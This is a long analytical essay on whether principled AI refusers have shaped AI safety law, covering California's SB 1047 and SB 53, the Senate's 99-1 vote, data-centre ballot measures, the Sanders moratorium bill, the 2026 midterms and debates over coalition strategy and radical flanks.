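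No London marcher has been shown to abstain from AI, and the real number of abstainers is unknown. On its form for the December march, Pull the Plug asked people for their postcode, their bloc and how they wanted to help, but not whether they used AI. Adding that question would have given a rough figure. Even in February, asking 100 of the 300 marchers, chosen at random, would have given an estimate of the share of abstainers to within about eight percentage points.

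## Have refusers changed AI safety law?

People who refuse AI on principle have not clearly changed any AI safety law. Unions, state officials, child-safety groups and residents have influenced several decisions about AI. Some refusers were probably among them, but nothing shows that their refusal made a difference.

A signature on a letter proves only that the signer took part. Strong evidence of influence would be a lawmaker's statement that refusers changed his mind, or a law that met a demand only refusers had made. It is weak evidence of refusers' influence if people who share their complaints helped bring about a result.

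| Decision | Outcome | Most likely influences | Evidence that refusers mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | AI companies, the governor's own doubts | None |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Signed | Its sponsor, safety groups, an expert panel | None |
| US Senate vote on state AI laws, 2025 | Ban on state laws dropped | State officials, musicians, child-safety groups | Weak |
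| Federal pre-emption, to December 2026 | No law passed | Democrats, states, privacy and consumer groups | None |
| Local data-centre votes, 2026 | Industry lost 40 of 41 | Residents | Weak |
| National data-centre moratorium | Proposed only | Bernie Sanders and his allies, residents, safety researchers | Weak |

### California's two safety bills

SB 1047, a bill by California state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

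The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill, as did an open letter from a group called Artists for Safe AI, according to Variety. More than 120 actors and producers signed the letter, including J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes. The National Organization for Women had also written to the governor, Gavin Newsom, according to its *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

The legislature had already passed SB 1047 when the Hollywood letter appeared on 24 September 2024, so it could influence only Newsom. He vetoed the bill five days later. He accepted that the threats were real but objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models, whatever people used them for. The bill would not have covered a cheap model that helped decide which patients got treatment. His objection is closer to the concerns of people campaigning against AI's immediate harms than to those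 of the bill's sponsors.

Performers did better with bills about their own work. Earlier that month, Newsom had signed two bills that SAG-AFTRA called a legislative priority. One made some contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable unless a lawyer or union represented the performer. The other required consent for digital replicas of dead performers. GovTech reports that the Hollywood letter thanked Newsom for these laws before urging him to sign SB 1047, which it described as "about protecting everyone". The day before the veto, he signed a bill requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, another concern of the creative industries.

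This is the clearest case of creative workers winning protections while safety rules made no progress. It doesn't show that the protections came at the expense of safety rules, since the actors' union supported both the performers' bills and SB 1047, and AI companies and investors fought SB 1047 much harder. But Newsom could side with Hollywood on AI by signing the performers' bills, without signing the bill those companies most wanted to stop.

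The campaign for SB 1047 is also poor evidence about refusers' influence. The letter asked for a law but did not ask anyone to stop using AI, and SAG-AFTRA accepts some uses of it.

After the veto, Newsom asked a panel of experts for advice. Wiener drew on its report for a milder bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The bill kept the requirement for large developers to publish safety plans and the protections for employees who report dangers. It also made developers report serious incidents to the state. Wiener dropped the compulsory audits, the shutdown requirement and the liability rules. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and safety groups sponsored it.

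Performers had separate priorities in 2025. SAG-AFTRA (2025) co-sponsored a bill on copyrighted training data with associations of concept artists and voice actors, but it did not pass that year. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Praises Governor Newsom for Taking Action ‘Against AI Abuse’*, Newsom signed a law that lets courts order the removal of unauthorised replicas while a case continues. Each group got a law that autumn through a different bill.

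### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years through a large budget bill. The Senate's version would have denied some federal broadband money to states that enforced their own AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Marsha Blackburn to remove the ban, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

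The 99 votes against the ban make its defeat look more certain than it was. Days earlier, Blackburn had reached a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter. Inside Privacy reports that the compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted certain state laws. In PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz says it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn hadn't backed out. Once she did, he urged the Senate to drop the ban, so most of the 99 senators were voting against a measure that its main supporter had already abandoned.

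Blackburn's change of mind therefore matters more than the final vote count. She objected to the compromise's wording. It exempted child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent, but only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could have used that condition to challenge the laws the exemption was supposed to protect.

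*On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, from Senator Blackburn's office, says she wanted to protect children, creators and conservatives, and mentions Tennessee's musicians in particular. It also cites opposition from 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Inside Privacy reports opposition from 40 attorneys general and from legislators in all 50 states.

Other opponents had different reasons. Common Sense Media objected in its *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* (2025) that states would have to choose between broadband money and laws that protect children. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* lists consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups and faith groups among the opponents. Safety campaigners feared that the ban would block state rules for the most powerful models when Congress had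 passed none of its own.

Musicians deserve some of the credit, since Blackburn named them as a reason. But a musician who wants control over his voice isn't necessarily refusing AI. In 2024 the country singer Randy Travis, who had lost most of his speech after a stroke, released a song in his own voice, which AI had recreated with his approval.

Safety campaigners were fortunate that the compromise failed, because Cruz had nearly found terms that satisfied some of the ban's opponents and gave the others nothing. Musicians and children's advocates would have received exemptions, though shaky ones, but California would still have had to choose between enforcing SB 53 and receiving the broadband money.

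### Pre-emption since the vote

Pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. After the Senate vote, President Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already pre-empted some state AI laws where the two conflicted.

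None of these measures is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each one, arguing that neither the president nor an agency can cancel state laws. Even so, Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

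In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft in June that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year. It displeased both camps. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names labour unions and consumer advocates among those who reacted.

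Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from giving AI developers new duties to disclose risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI, such as employers that screen CVs with it, but they would have much less power over the companies that train the models. This suits immediate-harms campaigners better than safety campaigners, because SB 53 deals with risk disclosure and incident reports.

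On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor" pre-emption instead, which would leave state laws stricter than the federal one in force. That would suit both camps, though courts might have to decide which law was stricter. Congress had not passed any version by the end of November. The organisations that visibly shaped the dispute were privacy groups, unions and consumer advocates, and there is no sign that refusers influenced it independently.

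### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, set conditions for companies seeking tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026).

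Residents who voted against data centres mostly had local reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) cites energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution, which Black environmental organisers had been fighting for years. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organiser from El Paso says rural Texans understood that the people closing their schools were also giving billions to data centres.

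None of these reasons requires a voter to give up chatbots. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports a Gallup finding that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. Pew found that 51% of adults never use chatbots. Even if all of them opposed the data centres, the other 19 percentage points would have to come from the 49% who use chatbots, or about four in ten users (19/49).

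Refusers who object to AI's energy use probably voted for these measures, but they are a small minority in most places, and other residents had enough reasons of their own to vote the same way. The votes protected particular towns but did nothing directly for AI safety, since keeping a data centre out of Edgewater doesn't make any company test its models.

### Sanders and the moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders has done more than any other politician to combine local anger about data centres with fear of superintelligence. In December 2025 he called for a national moratorium on building data centres. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at their research institute in Berkeley.

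The meeting may have affected how Sanders argued for a moratorium, but it can't have given him the idea. On 25 March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose one. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, describes the moratorium as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. In NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*, Sanders calls AI "literally an existential threat". Yudkowsky and Soares weren't his only source, since he had also publicly discussed AI's dangers with Geoffrey Hinton the previous November.

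The same bill can appeal to people with other worries. It would halt data center construction until the country has safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026). When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, she began with sexual deepfakes and surveillance by immigration officers (Office of Representative Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Many refusers share those complaints, but so do many people who use AI every day.

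By December, Sanders was also asking the Senate to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Safety researchers are more likely than refusers to have influenced that demand, because it is one they make themselves.

After the midterm elections, the Republican senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium on data centres. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) presents this as a response to his party's losses. In February, Hawley had co-sponsored a bill that would make data centres supply their own electricity so that households don't pay for it. The bill would not restrict which models companies could train.

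### Would fewer data centres slow dangerous AI?

A town's ban may only send a data centre to the next county. A national moratorium would be harder to escape, but companies could build abroad, as OpenAI and its partners planned to do in Abu Dhabi in 2025. To prevent this, the Sanders bill would restrict exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards, according to w.media's *Bernie, AOC propose AI data center moratorium bill* (2026). That would make moving abroad harder, but foreign companies could still build with equipment from elsewhere.

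After the elections, the investment bank Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American expansion (Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Suppose computing capacity would otherwise have doubled in two years, and the moratoria blocked all of that 45%. Capacity would then grow by 55%. Steady growth without moratoria would have reached that level in about 15 months, so two years of moratoria would leave the industry about nine months behind schedule. The real delay would probably be shorter, because some of the affected projects would merely start late or move.

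Companies would also choose what to cut, and they could raise chatbot prices and ration video generation while still training their most powerful models. Refusers might welcome that, but it would do little for safety campaigners. However, the largest training runs need huge amounts of computing power, and the enormous sites that supply it are the hardest to build without neighbours noticing and objecting.

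A moratorium may be more useful to safety campaigners as a bargaining tool. The Sanders bill would lift the halt only once Congress had passed safeguards, which would give AI companies a strong reason to stop opposing them. But those safeguards might cover electricity bills and jobs and barely address superintelligence.

### AI in the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and analysts disagree about how much AI contributed. Hashim concludes that AI didn't decide votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger about data centres helped shape key races.

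The poll results differ because the questions were different. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue when they could give any answer, and that 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem in another poll. But in an NBC exit poll, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Prompting probably raised that figure, as it did with non-users' reasons for avoiding chatbots.

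Campaigns thought AI could sway some voters. The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key races. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction.

*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections. The industry side spent $27.9 million, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

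| Campaign groups | Main backers | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists; OpenAI's president and his wife | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

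*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The industry did lose badly, but these records are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Hashim counts only one of Leading the Future's races as competitive. Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with 11 wins out of 11, but both groups opposed the Ohio senator Jon Husted, so his defeat is counted twice. Nine of the ten people they defeated were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. Public First's mixed results also suggest that party mattered more than AI policy.

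Groups can also improve their records by backing candidates who are sure to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency group that advertised a 92% success rate after winning all 74 of its safe or likely races but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White's spending total of $250 million for both industries is mostly cryptocurrency money, so it greatly overstates what AI groups spent.

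Refusers had no comparable group. Gage divides AI politics into six factions, and people who abstain from AI aren't one of them. The faction behind Guardrails Alliance objects to who controls AI, not to the technology. Anthropic, which refusers won't pay, also supplied part of the safety side's money by giving $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm.

Refusers could still matter as voters. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, argues that politics depends on "stitching together intense voters", even if they are few. Someone who gives up a tool as useful as AI on principle may well care enough to vote on the issue, but none of these polls asked voters whether they had given up AI on principle.

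The election's largest effect on safety law may come in 2027. Scott Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's support, and Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign it. Such a law would go further than SB 1047, but it could leave illustrators with no more control over their pictures than they have now.

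## Does an alliance with refusers help or harm the case for safety rules?

An alliance with refusers probably helps safety campaigners if everyone in it backs the same limit on advanced AI, but probably harms them if it becomes a general campaign against AI products. This is mostly a judgement, because researchers have measured only one of the main ways an alliance could backfire, and that was in the climate and animal rights movements.

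People who argue about such alliances usually have in mind everyone with a grievance against AI, not just those who refuse it on principle. This wider group includes workers, parents and neighbours of data centres, many of whom use chatbots.

### The case for an alliance

Alex McCoy organises left-wing allies for the campaign group Humans First. He told Transformer that persuasion alone will never give AI safety as much power as the industry gets from its money and political connections. He argues that Congress will pass laws on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape them. He also expects the people AI has already hurt to fight hardest.

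John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, fears extinction most but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". If a father in Ohio dislikes his employer's new AI policy and the data centre a company is building behind his son's school, Sherman would start with those complaints and get to superintelligence later. He also wants to make unsafe AI "bad for business", which would give customers as well as voters some influence.

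Votes are the most convincing part of this case. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, while opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballots that November. Money may be less of an obstacle than McCoy thought, since groups favouring stricter rules outspent the industry's side in the midterms, though partly with Anthropic's money. Customers have shown the least power so far, because the ChatGPT boycott reversed less than a day of OpenAI's growth.

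It is less clear that present grievances lead people to worry about extinction. McCoy calls job loss and surveillance symptoms of a disease, the unaccountable power of a few billionaires. But a publicly owned laboratory could also lose control of an AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to the field, argues that extinction is the message least likely to mobilise people and that immediate harms work better. That may be true of getting people to a meeting, but none of these advocates cites a study that followed such recruits to see whether they went on to campaign against superintelligence.

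### Could unions win a ban?

In *Automation and its Discontents*, the philosophers Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) propose a more ambitious alliance. They want a lasting ban on research into the most advanced AI, which would need strong public support for many years. Other philosophers had suggested using AI accidents to build that support. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, that a huge one might come too late, and that there may be no warning.

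Mass job losses would be harder to dismiss. If AI replaced workers quickly, unions in many countries could demand a ban together, and small businesses that feared ruin might join them. A freeze meant to protect jobs would also protect humanity.

The plan depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear gradually, some people find new ones, governments offer concessions, and those left behind may blame themselves for not retraining. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore accept that campaigners might have to let automation hurt workers first, and might even have to oppose measures that would reduce the harm. They admit that this is "ethically dubious" and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely. Workers would also have little reason to trust campaigners who had done nothing to protect them. The philosophers suggest that some campaigners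 could speed up automation while others organised the backlash, but they aren't sure this could stay secret.

Refusers would hinder a plan to recruit people angered by sudden job losses from automation. When Sabine Zetteler declines to replace her administrator with software, she prevents one of those losses. Safety campaigners could instead help unions resist automation now, which would be more honest but would also make sudden mass job losses less likely.

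Dangerous AI might also arrive before mass unemployment does. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors want profits, so companies have to sell each generation of AI widely before they can pay for the next. That reply looks weaker now that AI companies use their own models to speed up their research, because a company could build a dangerous system while most offices still used AI only for simple tasks like writing emails.

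### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, made the best-known case against a popular movement in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He starts from the fact that most people who want AI regulated have different reasons from safety campaigners. To recruit them, Leicht argues, a movement would have to appeal to fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies, and use simple slogans.

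Simple slogans are a problem because useful safety policy keeps changing. If a movement had formed around stopping AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, its demand would now be unworkable. Experts can drop a proposal when the facts change, but members of a movement may see that as betrayal. AI safety campaigners also have no clear measure of progress. Road safety campaigners could point to the number of deaths when they moved from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can measure how much the risk of extinction fell last year. Leicht expects more popular causes to take over the movement, and politicians to satisfy it with laws that do little to prevent catastrophe.

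He also thinks a movement could damage what safety campaigners already have. In his view, senators took opposition to the ban on state AI laws seriously because it looked spontaneous. If safety funders had organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have called it fake. Experts might lose credibility too, since the public would judge all AI safety work by its loudest protesters.

In a 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *How AI becomes a political crisis*, Leicht argued more specifically that the alliance would probably run into trouble because people who fear for their jobs want to pause the *deployment* of AI, meaning its use in workplaces, while safety campaigners want to pause its *development*. A law against AI agents in offices could satisfy an accountant even if companies kept building stronger models for their own use. Safety campaigners might then be worse off, because outsiders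 would see less of what those models could do.

This argument is better than the one about slogans because it involves a law that one ally would celebrate and the other would regret. Sterri and Skjelbred share the worry and think a ban on deployment would be a temporary victory at best, because investors could keep funding research while they waited for the ban to end.

McCoy calls Leicht's attitude a kind of "anti-politics". The public already ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so allies can't make it a much lower priority. Leicht's main historical example is also open to question. He says the campaign to leave the European Union won with a single demand but couldn't transfer its support to another issue, citing the UK Independence Party's weak results after the referendum. But Nigel Farage, who had led that party, later rebuilt much of its support around immigration, and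 his new party led British polls in 2025. This shows that movements can change their demands, though the new demands aren't necessarily better.

Experts haven't obviously lost credibility since Leicht wrote. After a year of marches and a walkout, at least one analyst expected the new Congress to pass a bill on testing powerful models, something experts had long proposed. Experts might have made more progress without the marches, but nobody can know.

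Leicht doesn't object to working with refusers as such, but he prefers narrow groups that each speak for one set of people. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. He also suggests groups for artists concerned about copyright. An illustrator who refuses image generators would fit well into such a group, as long as nobody tried to merge the group into a mass movement for AI safety.

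### One demand, many allies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a mass coalition, but only for a ban on superintelligence. Some people had urged them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons too, so that their message would be "anti-AI". They decline in *Keep the Coalition Large*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want the coalition to include both people who love AI art and people who hate it, and ask them to pursue their other causes separately. They cite the Cold War as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union regarded each other as a terrible threat but still cooperated to avoid nuclear war.

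Adding demands can shrink a coalition quickly. Suppose 70% of voters support each of five demands, and their opinions on each are independent. Only 17% would support all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Real opinions overlap more, and people often support a package they partly dislike. Still, anyone who makes AI art has a good reason to avoid a campaign against it.

If an alliance makes only one demand, refusers' other concerns can go unaddressed. An illustrator, for example, could help win a ban on superintelligence and get no help with her copyright claim. Bernie Sanders's data-centre bill is broader and also includes safeguards for workers, consumers and the environment. That gives more groups a reason to join, but a group may leave once its own demand is met.

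Keeping to one demand protects the coalition from the takeover Leicht fears, but the demand is blunt, and he thinks demands of that kind will go out of date. Bluntness does little harm if a ban on superintelligence is the right policy, but it could do a lot if good policy is technical and changes every year.

### Four ways an alliance could backfire

Even a well-designed coalition could suffer from what refusers believe or do. The table separates what researchers have measured from what people only suspect.

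| Possible effect | Measured | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Refusers know less about AI and lose influence | Many non-users worry about AI | Whether refusers understand it less or persuade fewer people |
| Refusal makes AI a party issue | Democrats are more concerned than Republicans | Whether refusers widen the gap |
| Disbelief in AI's abilities weakens demands to control it | No direct measurement | The whole effect |
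| Extreme acts help or hurt moderates | Small gains for moderates in other movements | The effect of violence on AI safety groups |

### What refusers give up by leaving

People who don't use AI can easily fall behind on what it can do. If a campaigner tells a town council that AI can't write working software, a councillor who has used it for that may stop listening. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstand the situation, and gave water use in data centres as an example.

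The journalist Jasmine Sun claimed more broadly in jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) that caring a lot about AI no longer goes with knowing a lot about it. She observed this in her reporting and didn't measure it. Artificial Futures' *Artificial Debates* reports some figures that fit her claim, from a survey of nearly 3,000 British adults. In a group labelled "Disengaged Traditionalists", 83% were concerned about AI, though only 31% had ever used it. But people can read about a technology without using it, and the survey didn't select people who refuse on principle.

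People also learn little about some of AI's effects from using a chatbot. A farmer can describe what a data centre did to her water supply without having used ChatGPT. Cathy Rogers, a consultant with the protest research group Social Change Lab, thinks experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects.

Refusers who leave may lose influence as well as knowledge, as Hirschman warned. An ordinary customer loses very little influence by leaving, because AI companies take little notice of any one subscriber, but an engineer loses much more. OpenAI's staff probably did more than its customers to change the Pentagon contract, and they could do so because they still worked there.

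An alliance could make up for some of what refusers lose by not using AI. Safety researchers can test the models and explain what they found, and refusers can bring in neighbours, colleagues and voters whom the researchers would not otherwise meet. This works only if refusers believe the test results.

### AI as a party issue

Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, points out that climate change became a partisan issue in the United States and says AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". If giving up chatbots became a sign of being left-wing, some conservatives might reject safety rules because of who supported them. This would matter in 2027, when a safety bill passed by a Democratic Congress would still need President Trump's signature.

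Democrats are already much more worried about AI than Republicans, but there is no evidence that refusers caused the gap. Like the organisers of QuitGPT, Democrats may simply distrust technology billionaires who support Trump.

Party may not be the main division in American AI politics. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the division is better understood as one between populists and institutionalists. For example, Sanders and the Republican senator Josh Hawley have both called for a moratorium on data centres. The article also says that complaints about dignity and authenticity, such as having to talk to an AI customer-service agent, have had little political effect. Many refusers make these complaints, so if the article is right, refusal may be too weak a political force to divide the parties.

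Safety campaigners can still reduce the risk by choosing speakers from both parties and keeping unrelated left-wing causes off the platform. That could put off some refusers, who may see those causes as part of the same fight.

### If AI is only hype

Allying with refusers who think AI is overrated could plausibly weaken the case for safety rules, but there is no direct evidence that the two groups' conflicting claims have lost safety campaigners any support. If one ally tells a senator that superintelligence could kill everyone and another says it is a sales pitch, the senator has an easy excuse to do nothing. The dispute between safety campaigners and critics such as Emily Bender shows that this contradiction is real. People who think AI is overrated also have less reason to support a ban on a system they don't expect anyone to build.

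Sceptics who think companies exaggerate what AI can do may want strict rules that make companies prove their claims. But tests of those claims might not be the ones safety campaigners need. A test of whether a chatbot gives accurate medical advice won't show whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon.

People seem able to support regulation without agreeing about what AI can do. Artificial Futures reports a British survey in which 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe. It predicts that a politician will turn such feelings into a demand to ban AI outright, because radical messages are easier to communicate than moderate ones. A voter who thinks AI is useless and a voter who thinks it is deadly could both support a ban. They would be more likely to disagree later, when lawmakers had to decide which systems it covered.

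### Attacks on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days, police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection with the 20-year-old. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

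The man had written online about the danger of extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many people in AI safety also condemned it, but some Instagram users asked where they could contribute to a bail fund. Those comments show that some people enjoyed the news, but they don't show how many did or whether any of them refused to use AI.

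The arrested man's reported writings were about extinction, and nothing suggests he abstained from AI. Safety campaigners therefore risk being associated with violence whether or not they work with refusers. Other grievances can lead to violence too. Days before the attacks on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS".

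Transformer suggests that a broad coalition might make attacks less likely by giving angry people something peaceful to do. It points out that the climate movement grew enormously without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This is a reasonable guess based on one movement.

### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's most extreme members do to its moderates. The moderates may look more reasonable by comparison, or the public may blame them for what the extremists did.

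*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate one in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first experiment, some participants read about an animal rights group that held peaceful marches, while others read that the group blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

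In experiments by Simpson and colleagues, extreme tactics reduced support for the group that used them but increased support for the moderates. In the second experiment, on climate change, average support for the moderate group was 73 when the other group was extreme and 69 when it was peaceful. The gain in each experiment was about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small compared with the usual differences between people. Simpson and colleagues warn that people are more likely to contrast two groups when they read about them in quick succession. In real politics, opponents would also try to convince the public that the moderates and extremists belonged together.

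Evidence from real protests is weaker. Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, spent a week blocking the M25 motorway. It reported in Big Issue that people who knew about the protest became more likely to support Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the survey had no comparison group cut off from that week's news, so something else may have contributed. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) say in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* that surveys around real events support this effect only "to a very small extent".

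Their own research suggests that disruption brings attention more reliably than it changes minds. Of 250 people they surveyed in July 2023, 83% had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 17 could describe its demand accurately. The number of press articles mentioning oil and gas licences, the subject of that demand, rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August. The protests didn't measurably change public concern about climate change. But ministers used the group to justify harsher protest laws and called the opposition Labour Party the group's political wing. Opponents could try to link safety researchers to violent extremists in the same way.

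### What happened to Insulate Britain

Insulate Britain blocked major roads in 2021 to demand that the government insulate homes. In February 2022 it announced "with an extremely heavy heart" that it had failed, according to The Earthbound Report's *What can we learn from Insulate Britain?* (2022). But Rogers, drawing on Social Change Lab's research, told Transformer that the roadblocks were unpopular but drew so much attention to insulation that moderate groups could win real changes in policy. The psychologist Colin Davis (2022) also found evidence that insulation had risen up the political agenda.

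The government announced a £1 billion insulation scheme that November. Climate Emergency Fund's *Great Britain dedicates 1 billion pounds to home insulation* credits the protests, but the fund pays for disruptive climate activism and has an interest in saying so. Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime and energy bills had risen sharply, which gave ministers a strong reason to insulate homes even without the motorway protests. The protests may have made insulation a more familiar answer to high bills, but they can't account for the whole scheme.

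### Would the same happen with AI?

Evidence about roadblocks is a poor guide to the effects of petrol bombs. No survey appears to have compared support for AI safety groups before and after the attacks on Altman's home, but PauseAI still grew rapidly that September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Leicht accepts that extremists can help moderates, but only if the public can tell them apart. He doubts that it can in AI safety, where few people know the organisations and the same funders may support both protesters and policy experts. Social Change Lab also thinks the effect may work best in large movements with clear divisions. Safety groups therefore have good reason to distance themselves quickly from anyone who encourages violence. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged in which he said the "proper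 reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want AI shut down.

The experiments are more reassuring about people who only refuse to use AI. Simpson and colleagues also varied how radical the first group's aims were. In the animal rights experiment, demanding an end to all use of animals made that group less popular but had no clear effect on support for the moderates. Abstainers hold a radical position, that people should give up AI entirely, but not using AI is a very mild tactic. If AI politics works in the same way, they may put people off abstaining without doing much harm to a safety group that works with them.
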